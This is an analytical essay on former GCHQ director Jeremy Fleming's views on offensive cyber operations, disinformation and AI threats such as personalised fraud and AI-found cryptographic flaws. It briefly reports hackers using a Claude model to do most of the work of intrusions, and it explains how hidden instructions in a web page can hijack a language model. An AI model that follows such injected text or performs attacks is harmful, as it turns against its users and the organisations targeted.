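Both accounts can be true if the agencies watched for Russian operations as part of their normal work but never went back to assess the referendum as a whole. Even so, Fleming gave an assurance about the agencies' efforts without reporting any findings, which does not address the committee's complaint that there was no assessment.

Such an assessment might have established what Russia tried, but probably not whether it changed the result. Martin told the Foreign Affairs Committee to separate intent from impact. He had given evidence to the 2020 inquiry about Russian activity around Scotland's 2014 independence referendum, and now called the quality of that effort "risible". He also quoted Sir Alex Younger, who said on leaving MI6 in 2020 that he had seen no Russian interference in Britain that had any strategic effect. Thornberry objected that nobody likes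 to admit that lies or fake accounts have influenced them. She is right that this makes the effect easy to miss, which is a reason to do the research Martin wanted, but not to assume that the effect is large.

### From Islamic State to the National Cyber Force

Besides exposing hostile activity online, a state can disrupt the people responsible, which GCHQ had been learning to do since the war in Afghanistan. Fleming gave the first substantial public account of this work in GCHQ's *Speech at CyberUK18* (2018), delivered in Manchester that April. He said that GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence had conducted a major offensive cyber campaign against Islamic State, the first time Britain had "systematically and persistently" degraded an opponent's online activity as part of a wider military campaign.

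"Did it work? I think it did," Fleming said. He said that at times in 2017 Islamic State had found it almost impossible to spread propaganda online, use its normal channels or trust its own publications. The claim is plausible but difficult to test, because the group was also losing territory that year and, as Fleming acknowledged, technology companies had increased their efforts to remove its material. He did not say how much of the decline was due to each.

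In Singapore in February 2019, Fleming defined what makes a state a cyber power, and he repeated the definition in Glasgow that spring. Computer Weekly's *Cyber power needs wider discussion, says GCHQ director* quotes him as saying that a state must be able "to disrupt, deny or even destroy", but only "in extremis" and in accordance with international law. He also wanted new, less military language for the subject and international agreement on rules and ethical norms.

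The government created the National Cyber Force (NCF) in 2020 and announced it that November. It grew out of an earlier offensive cyber programme and combines staff from GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence and MI6 under one command. Fleming discussed it a few weeks later at Chatham House's *Digital Competition* event with General Sir Patrick Sanders, who led the military's side. He said the NCF would disrupt criminals and terrorists, counter hostile cyber operations and support the armed forces. He said it would also act against misinformation "where it meets a threshold", which he did not define, and respond to states whose individual acts were too small to justify force but together did serious harm.

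By then "in extremis" no longer described the practice well. Fleming said cyber capabilities were not "exquisite red buttons" to keep in a cupboard for special occasions, and Sanders said a combined team was already operating every day. Daily operations are compatible with "in extremis" if only the destructive ones are a last resort, but a listener in Singapore would probably have expected operations to be less frequent.

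### Changing what an opponent believes

*Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023) is the fullest explanation of the National Cyber Force's (NCF) methods. Fleming signed the foreword with General Sir Jim Hockenhull, Sanders's successor, and the NCF wrote the rest. The paper's central idea, the "doctrine of cognitive effect", is that operations should change how opponents behave by affecting what they know, whom they can reach and how far they trust their own technology.

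The NCF reported that interfering with a system over time often has more effect than disabling it completely, though destruction remains an option. It also said that opponents may never realise a cyber operation caused their trouble. Suppose a hostile group relies on a server to coordinate its work. If the NCF destroys the server, the group knows it has been attacked and may have a replacement running within days. If messages sometimes arrive late, or files don't match, the group may spend weeks checking its equipment and suspecting its own members. Fleming described the same effect in 2018 when he said that Islamic State could not trust its own publications.

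The NCF set itself three principles. *Accountable* means acting legally and ethically. *Precise* means timing and targeting each operation using a detailed understanding of the systems involved. *Calibrated* means assessing the likely impact, including the risk of escalation, and adjusting as circumstances change.

The National Cyber Force says these principles, which do not include truthfulness, distinguish its influence work from the large-scale disinformation of Britain's adversaries. Some of the work it described relies on facts, such as covertly exposing the state behind a disinformation site. But it also described sowing distrust within criminal gangs and terrorist cells, and undermining opponents' confidence in their data, either of which might involve deception. There is a reasonable case for deceiving a terrorist cell, even if deceiving the public would be unacceptable. Still, the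 Government Information Cell's promise to deal only in facts does not obviously extend to the NCF, and the difference between the NCF and its adversaries depends on whom it targets, on what scale and under whose control.

Specialists received the paper fairly well. RUSI's *Evaluating the National Cyber Force's 'Responsible Cyber Power in Practice'* called it a significant step forward in transparency. Harknett, Fischerkeller and Goldman (2023), in *U.K. National Cyber Force, Responsible Cyber Power, and Cyber Persistence Theory*, thought it further validated their theory that states gain security online by operating continuously rather than by threatening to retaliate. The NCF paper shows that British practitioners think along similar lines, but not that the approach works. The NCF admitted that the effect of covert operations is often very hard to measure. It can usually tell whether a device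 has stopped working, but not whether this prevented the opponent from achieving anything.

### Judging operations that nobody can see

Fleming wanted the paper to give like-minded governments a basis for agreeing on a shared vision, according to Army Technology's *UK provides transparency on cyber operations*. But the NCF doesn't normally acknowledge its operations, because this would remove the ambiguity and help opponents defend themselves. The UK government has disclosed only broad categories of operations, including countering state disinformation and reducing the threat of foreign interference in elections.

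Officials say that ministers and inspectors oversee the National Cyber Force (NCF) on the public's behalf. The Foreign and Defence Secretaries are jointly accountable for it, and the overseers who inspect GCHQ also cover the NCF. This oversight constrains the force, but outsiders learn about the procedure and little about the operations. At Chatham House, an audience member asked whether military personnel might take part in targeting British citizens. Sanders replied that any activity would be legal and ethical. Fleming rejected the phrase "targeting chain" and agreed with Sanders, but neither described a case that the rules would forbid.

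Patricia Lewis, Chatham House's director of international security research, asked Fleming about unintended consequences. He pointed to WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading attacks in 2017 that went much further than he thought the states behind them had intended, and said he knew of no responsible state that was designing such tools. He also mentioned Stuxnet, a self-spreading program that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment and that experts widely attribute to America and Israel. If they are right, a close ally of Britain had built such a tool about a decade earlier, which makes it harder to assume that a state will act responsibly because it is a democracy.

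Outsiders can sometimes check the NCF's standard on self-spreading code, because researchers find and analyse such code. They cannot check most of its other commitments this way. The government could help by describing old operations once the danger has passed, as Fleming did in outline for operations against Islamic State. The argument continues in *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues, 2026), a collection that includes a chapter on the three principles called "The Illusion of Restraint".

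Secrecy also conflicts with the policy of releasing intelligence that Fleming praised in Canberra. An agency that discovers a disinformation network can expose it, which warns the public but alerts the operators, or disrupt it covertly. Martin described this conflict to MPs, citing a 2018 American operation that the public learned of only through leaks. The operation took the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm in St Petersburg, offline before the midterm elections.

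### Why hitting back is not enough

In Canberra, Fleming answered commentators who were surprised that Russia had not launched a devastating cyber attack on Ukraine. He said GCHQ had never considered a "catastrophic cyber-attack" central to Russian doctrine, and that people waiting for a "cyber Pearl Harbour" misjudged how such operations work in war. The NCSC had instead seen persistent attempts to disrupt Ukrainian government and military systems, with some apparent spillover into nearby countries.

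He said this after the expected attack had not happened, when it was easier to argue. NotPetya had also shown that Russia could not be relied on to show restraint. But his account fits the NCF's view that cyber operations are rarely decisive alone and do more when combined with other action. It also credits Ukraine's defenders, whom he praised in the same speech. On the 2026 podcast, he attributed part of their success to preparations that began after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, including moving government systems to the cloud.

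On the podcast The Rest Is Politics: Leading, Fleming applied similar reasoning to cybercrime. He said that after a serious attack ministers naturally ask how Britain can use cyber operations to hit back at the criminals, "but it doesn't work like that". Many of the criminals are in countries where British police cannot reach them, and some have links to the Russian state. By his figures, about 600,000 British businesses suffered some kind of cyber attack in a year with 200 prosecutions under the Computer Misuse Act.

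This seems at odds with his 2020 list, which included criminals among the NCF's first targets, but the difference is mostly timing. The NCF may need a long time to prepare an operation, and can choose a moment when disruption will hurt a gang most. Retaliation comes after the damage, and the gang can often replace what it loses. When criminals attacked Jaguar Land Rover, they got in through a fairly peripheral system and stopped production for weeks. Fleming put the cost at nearly £2 billion, and a counter-attack would not have restarted the factories. He thought companies should make themselves harder to attack, which is difficult but "not as hard as dealing with the mess afterwards".

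## What Fleming has said about AI since 2023

On 18 April 2023, shortly before he left GCHQ, Fleming briefed Rishi Sunak's Cabinet on AI alongside Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than five months earlier, and Italy had just announced a temporary block on it. Very little of the briefing became public. According to LBC's *GCHQ chief warns ministers at Cabinet meeting of AI risks* (2023), Downing Street called the briefing "clear-eyed" and named only one risk, disinformation. When reporters asked whether ministers had considered a threat to humanity's existence, the Prime Minister's spokesman said the government was "well aware" of the risks from artificial general intelligence. Ministers also agreed that Britain needed regulation that kept people safe without preventing innovation. Downing Street did not say what Fleming had advised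 on existential risk or regulation.

It was reasonable to watch for disinformation with a general election approaching, though the Alan Turing Institute later found no conclusive evidence that AI fakes had meaningfully affected election results in 2024. Since the briefing, Fleming has mentioned crime more often than elections in his public remarks.

### The Aspen panel

Fleming spoke about crime at the Aspen Security Forum in Colorado on 19 July 2024, hours after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike had disabled computers around the world. In the forum's rough transcript, *Securing Trust in the Global Digital Economy* (2024), the moderator asks whether a Dr Evil is out there. Fleming replied that thousands of criminals were profiting from weak systems, and that he worried about them "a lot more than a nefarious state actor". He also worried about states, and thought that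 those breaking into essential American services could only be preparing for later attacks. But he said crime undermines trust in the whole digital system, and that the authorities rarely impose consequences on the people responsible.

Fleming complained that everyone overuses the term AI, which makes it harder for the public to join the conversation. He wanted society to work out a "licence to operate" for the next generation of technology, including transparency, legislation and regulation. The phrase fits GCHQ better than AI, because Parliament can take powers away from an intelligence agency, but no single body can withdraw permission from AI companies in several countries.

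Fleming also said that, soon after he became director, he asked GCHQ's AI specialists how they were speeding up their work. In his paraphrase, they told him not to worry, because these were the same algorithms they had used since Alan Turing's time. He added that they didn't really mean it. He described what may be the same meeting in his foreword to GCHQ's 2021 paper, where he called the examples "eye-opening".

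Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, argued on the panel that AI could reverse an old disadvantage for defenders, who have to be right every time while an attacker has to be right only once. Software that finds and repairs flaws quickly leaves the attacker fewer chances. Fleming agreed that defence still had the advantage, but expected to worry more once AI tools gained "agency", the ability to carry out tasks by themselves. He worried most about whether institutions could keep up.

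### An accelerant of existing threats

Fleming gave his fullest account of AI in the February 2026 interview on The Rest Is Politics: Leading. He said that, at present, AI accelerates existing threats. It lets criminals and hostile states do what they did before, but more effectively, more convincingly and in more languages.

His example was Japan, where he does a lot of work. He said the Japanese language used to insulate the country from some cyber attacks, but large language models had made attackers much more effective there than they were a few years ago. This is an experienced adviser's observation, and he gave no figures to support it. A criminal who spoke no Japanese once had to hire someone who did, or send a clumsy translation that most readers would distrust. A language model can now write a fluent message at almost no cost. Accelerating an old method can therefore create what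 is effectively a new threat for a Japanese company that had rarely received a convincing fraudulent email.

### Bob and the £500

Fleming expected hyper-personalisation to come next, with deceptive messages each tailored to one person using data about their life, contacts and movements. To explain it, he imagined having stayed the night before with a friend called Bob.

In an example Fleming gave, Bob receives a text in Fleming's name saying that he has lost his wallet and asking for £50. Bob would probably ignore it. A second version says that Fleming had an awful journey in from Teddington, that Alastair Campbell asked him some tricky questions, that he was a bit grumpy, and that someone stole his wallet on the way out, so he can't get home. Fleming thought Bob would hesitate over this one, even though it asks for £500.

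| Detail | What the fraudster needs | Effect on Bob |
|---|---|---|
| The journey from Teddington | Fleming's location or travel plans | It matches what Bob knows about that morning |
| Campbell's questions | Fleming's diary | It places Fleming somewhere Bob may expect him to be |
| The grumpiness | Nothing, since a language model can invent it | It sounds like a friend talking |
| The stolen wallet | Nothing | It gives a reason for the request |

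The most useful fact for the fraudster is that Fleming stayed with Bob, which the message does not state. The fraudster has to know this because the same text would puzzle almost anyone else. Fleming said that all this was "quite trivial" for someone with access to his diary and to other data about him that was probably already available.

The details convince Bob because he assumes that only Fleming, or someone close to him, would know them. Once software can collect such facts easily, they no longer prove identity, and Bob would do better to ring Fleming on a number he already has.

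Cost has kept this kind of fraud rare. Suppose one person in 10,000 sends £50 in reply to the generic text, and one in 100 sends £500 in reply to the detailed one. The generic text then earns an average of half a penny per message, and the detailed one earns £5. That is poor pay for an hour spent researching each victim, so only rich targets are worth the trouble. If a program does the research for a few pence, it becomes profitable to target everyone. This is what Fleming meant by hyper-personalisation "at a population scale", which he thought wasn't far off.

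There is some experimental support for this. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues used AI to research volunteers online and write each of them a personalised email. About 54 per cent clicked the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts, compared with 12 per cent of a group that received generic emails. The study had only 101 participants, and clicking a link is a much smaller step than sending £500.

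Rory Stewart described a more dramatic result that he had heard about at a dinner. He said that people running a university experiment sent invitations to speak at a conference, followed up with an AI-generated voice call, and got 80 per cent of their targets to click. This account is second-hand, and Stewart did not say how many people would have clicked without the call.

### Fraud before bioweapons

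Stewart's other worry from the dinner was that AI might help someone create a biological weapon. Fleming answered that people like going to "the sci-fi end of the spectrum", but that the "much more proximate and worrying threats" were crime, fraud and other harm across whole populations. He still wanted governments to watch chemical and biological risks, and said this was why Britain and America had set up AI security institutes.

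The case for "proximate" is good, because fraud is already the crime a British person is most likely to suffer. "Worrying" is harder to defend, because it also depends on how bad each outcome would be. Suppose fraud costs a country £10 billion a year, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance of a biological attack that would cost £2 trillion. The expected yearly loss from an attack would be £20 billion, twice the loss from fraud. Nobody knows the real probability, so it is unclear which threat is more worrying. Fleming's complaint that fraud gets too little attention doesn't depend on that ranking.

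### Does "accelerant" still fit?

Much of the evidence on cyber attacks fits Fleming's description. In May 2026 Shehzad Charania, GCHQ's director of legal affairs and policy, said on a podcast from the law firm Skadden (2026) that the most advanced AI was helping people find vulnerabilities faster and at greater scale. He said organisations that had neglected basic security would be increasingly exposed, and he told company boards to prepare to install updates quickly across all their systems.

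Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. The techniques were mostly familiar, but Claude's role in the attacks was an example of the "agency" that Fleming had said in Aspen would worry him more.

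Cryptography is a harder case for him. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic described how a model working with one researcher found a new attack on HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures meant to resist quantum computers. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. The model found the attack in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Each bit of strength doubles an attacker's work, so going from 128 bits to 64 would cut that work by a factor of about 18 billion billion. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

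In November, Anthropic published a new quantum algorithm for attacking some related systems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of specialists, found that the algorithm did not break the current American standards but expected the attack to improve.

The model found a weakness that human experts had missed. "Accelerant" is the wrong word for that, because no criminal was already doing it more slowly. Fleming's description was still fair in February, since he was describing only what criminals and hostile states were doing at the time, and here a company found the weakness and published it before anyone had deployed HAWK. By July, the description was out of date as a guide to what governments should prepare for, because an attacker who found a similar flaw in a system already in use would have good reason to keep it secret.

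### Insecure design, standards and regulation

Stewart asked whether Britain and America had let the internet stay insecure because their own agencies benefited from getting into other people's systems. Fleming said that, as far as he understood, this was never a reason, and that it would have been "criminally negligent". He said GCHQ gained far more from making technology secure for most people most of the time. That principle is sensible, but the 2013 Snowden leaks described American and British programmes to defeat or weaken commercial encryption. Fleming was at MI5 then, so he may well have been describing GCHQ as he later found it.

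Fleming agreed that engineers had designed the internet badly, and said "we're doing the same again with artificial intelligence". Protocols from thirty years ago still cause trouble. Email's original design, for example, did not check who had sent a message, and engineers have spent decades adding checks that not everyone uses.

The comparison with AI is only partly right. Companies replace their leading models every few months, while the internet's basic protocols have lasted for decades, so AI companies have more chances to correct mistakes. But some weaknesses carry over from one model to the next. A language model processes its instructions and the material it is given as one stream of text, so a malicious web page can contain hidden instructions that the model may follow. If thousands of businesses build products around such models before anyone has a reliable fix, replacing the model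 will not be enough.

Fleming wanted to prevent this mainly through technical standards, international agreements and better incentives. He called regulation and legislation "the last resort", for when things go wrong. His interest in incentives went back to his arrival at GCHQ, when he asked its systems engineers how the place worked. He expected a detailed plan, but they told him it all ran on incentives. Anne Neuberger, then a White House adviser, had described an incentive scheme in Aspen. Manufacturers could put a label on baby monitors and routers that passed a security test. The label would help careful firms win customers, and taking part would be voluntary.

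A label works better when the buyer bears the risk than when someone else does. For example, a fraudster might use a badly protected AI model to deceive Bob, who never chose that model. The company behind the model has little reason to pay for better safeguards unless the law makes it liable, and liability is itself an incentive. Leaving legislation until last is also hard to reconcile with Fleming's warning that governments will one day see AI do something they don't like and "be rushing to catch up".

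### Governance without the word "regulation"

That warning was part of his case for global governance of AI, which was his answer when Stewart asked what people were missing about technology. He suggested working through an alliance of like-minded countries, starting with just a few nations, or using an established multilateral partnership, which he thought less likely. He did not say what any of these groups would decide or enforce. An alliance of like-minded countries would be the easiest to agree on, but it would presumably exclude China, which Fleming had just said was dominating large language models together with America. If the rules bound only one of those two countries, its companies might also be reluctant to follow them.

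Fleming said he was "deliberately not saying regulation", though it might be part of governance. Stewart asked, "Is that because you're working for tech companies?" Fleming replied, "I'm working for tech." Campbell joked that he was a quantum physicist, and Fleming returned to governance without saying whether his work had influenced his choice of words.

His business roles are a matter of public record. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised former officials on the jobs they wanted to take, and ACOBA's *Fleming, Jeremy* lists ten roles that he took up after leaving GCHQ:

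- In finance, he became an adviser to Mastercard, the investment firm CVC Capital Partners and the bank Mizuho, and joined a strategic council at the insurer Swiss Re.
- In technology, he became an adviser to Quantexa, SandboxAQ, the satellite-imaging company Planet Labs and Nihon Cyber Defence. He also became chairman of Exponential-e's risk and technology committee and of the advisory board at Gallos, which invests in security technology.

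Some of the companies confirm this themselves. Quantexa's *Sir Jeremy Fleming* lists him among the company's leaders and says he advises global businesses on cyber, technology trends and geopolitics. SandboxAQ (2024) announced him as a senior adviser and said his experience would help with its security platform. He has since joined the board of a quantum computing company, according to a company press release in The Quantum Insider's *Former Director of UK's Intelligence and Cybersecurity Agency Joins Oxford Quantum Circuits*.

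Several of these roles relate to subjects he discussed in the interview. Mastercard has an obvious interest in fraud, and ACOBA's *Aboca Advice* (2024) describes the post at Nihon Cyber Defence, a Japanese security firm, as paid. Dunton (2024), in *Former GCHQ boss takes up jobs with government contractors*, reported that three of the four employers in one batch of approvals had links with government. Listeners should know about these interests, but they don't make his arguments about fraud and standards any better or worse.

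### Adopting AI or building it

Fleming did not think Britain should try to recreate OpenAI or Anthropic. "We shouldn't waste our time doing that," he said. He would spend the next available pound on adopting AI properly and adapting to it. He also wanted much more public education, because he expected the change to come in years rather than decades. He accepted that America and China dominate large language models but thought Britain had advantages elsewhere. He also thought the next generation of AI might need new methods that Europeans could build on. He did not think sovereignty required every layer of the technology to be European.

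Cost favours Fleming's preference for adopting AI over building a British copy of a leading laboratory, which would be very expensive and might still be behind when it opened. But the discovery about HAWK shows a risk in this approach. Cryptography for Britain's most sensitive secrets sits at the top of Fleming's pyramid, yet American companies now own some of the best tools for finding weaknesses in it. Britain can use those tools only as long as the companies and the American government allow it. It could reduce the risk without building a rival to OpenAI, for example by keeping several suppliers and enough specialists and computing power to run capable models itself, but that would take some of the money Fleming wanted to spend on adoption.

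Fleming put more emphasis on sovereignty when he became chairman of StirlingX, a British drone maker, in October 2025. UKTN's *StirlingX names former GCHQ director as chairman* (2025) quotes him as saying that drones "deployed autonomously and at scale are going to change all our lives", and praising the company's AI-powered "sovereign capability". He was promoting a firm he had just joined. His comments are consistent with what he said about large language models if he thinks Britain can compete in drones but not in large language models.

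### Keast-Butler and Metreweli

Anne Keast-Butler, Fleming's successor at GCHQ, gave the agency's first annual lecture at Bletchley Park on 27 May 2026. She called AI "an unstoppable force" and warned that others were using it as a weapon in ways that fell just short of traditional warfare, Newsday (2026) reported. She said Britain and its allies had a "narrowing window" to stay ahead of countries such as China, according to AM 920 The Answer's *UK cyberspying chief calls AI 'an unstoppable force' and warns about Russia*. In Aspen, Fleming had put criminals ahead of hostile states, whereas she concentrated on states. That might be expected of a serving director whose agency watches Russia every day. The two groups also overlap, because some criminals have links to the Russian state.

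She was also following Fleming's advice about adopting AI. GCHQ was developing an AI-powered cyber shield, according to CyberScoop's *UK spy chief labels AI 'unstoppable force'*, and had spent several months building defences that use AI agents. Neither she nor Fleming has publicly explained how an analyst would review the decisions of agents that act in seconds, though GCHQ's 2021 reasoning about firewalls suggests that people would exercise most of their control before the agents act.

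At the Doha Forum on 5 December, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, went further than Fleming. In *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*, she said technology was "accelerating the pace and scale of every threat", which is close to Fleming's wording, and that it "makes deception cheap", which his story about Bob also illustrates. But she also said MI6 was tracking "potentially catastrophic risks", according to ABC News' *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead* (2026). These included rogue actors using AI to develop chemical, biological or autonomous weapons, or to attack the cryptography on which the world economy depends. She described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI, as "imminent", and wanted mechanisms to ensure that people could still oversee and control the results.

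In February, Fleming had mentioned chemical and biological risks as something to watch and had not discussed self-improvement. The head of MI6 spoke ten months later, after rapid progress in AI, and he might have put it differently by then. She did not say that a biological attack was closer than mass fraud, so her speech does not show that he was wrong about which dangers were nearer. It does suggest that she would not dismiss dangers such as a biological attack as science fiction.

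They agreed that no country can manage AI alone, and Metreweli, like Fleming, did not want to rely on regulation, which she said would lag behind the technology. She asked developers to adopt an "adaptive moral framework" before the law compelled them to. She was more specific than Fleming about what governments and companies should do. Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a global agreement, and *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China* (Lin, 2026) reported that she also wanted crisis hotlines with Beijing and independent testing of models before release. Hotlines need much less trust than a treaty, and rival governments have used them before. But they help officials once something has gone wrong, and only the testing might stop a dangerous model from reaching the public. She was relying on companies from Silicon Valley to Shanghai to agree to that testing.
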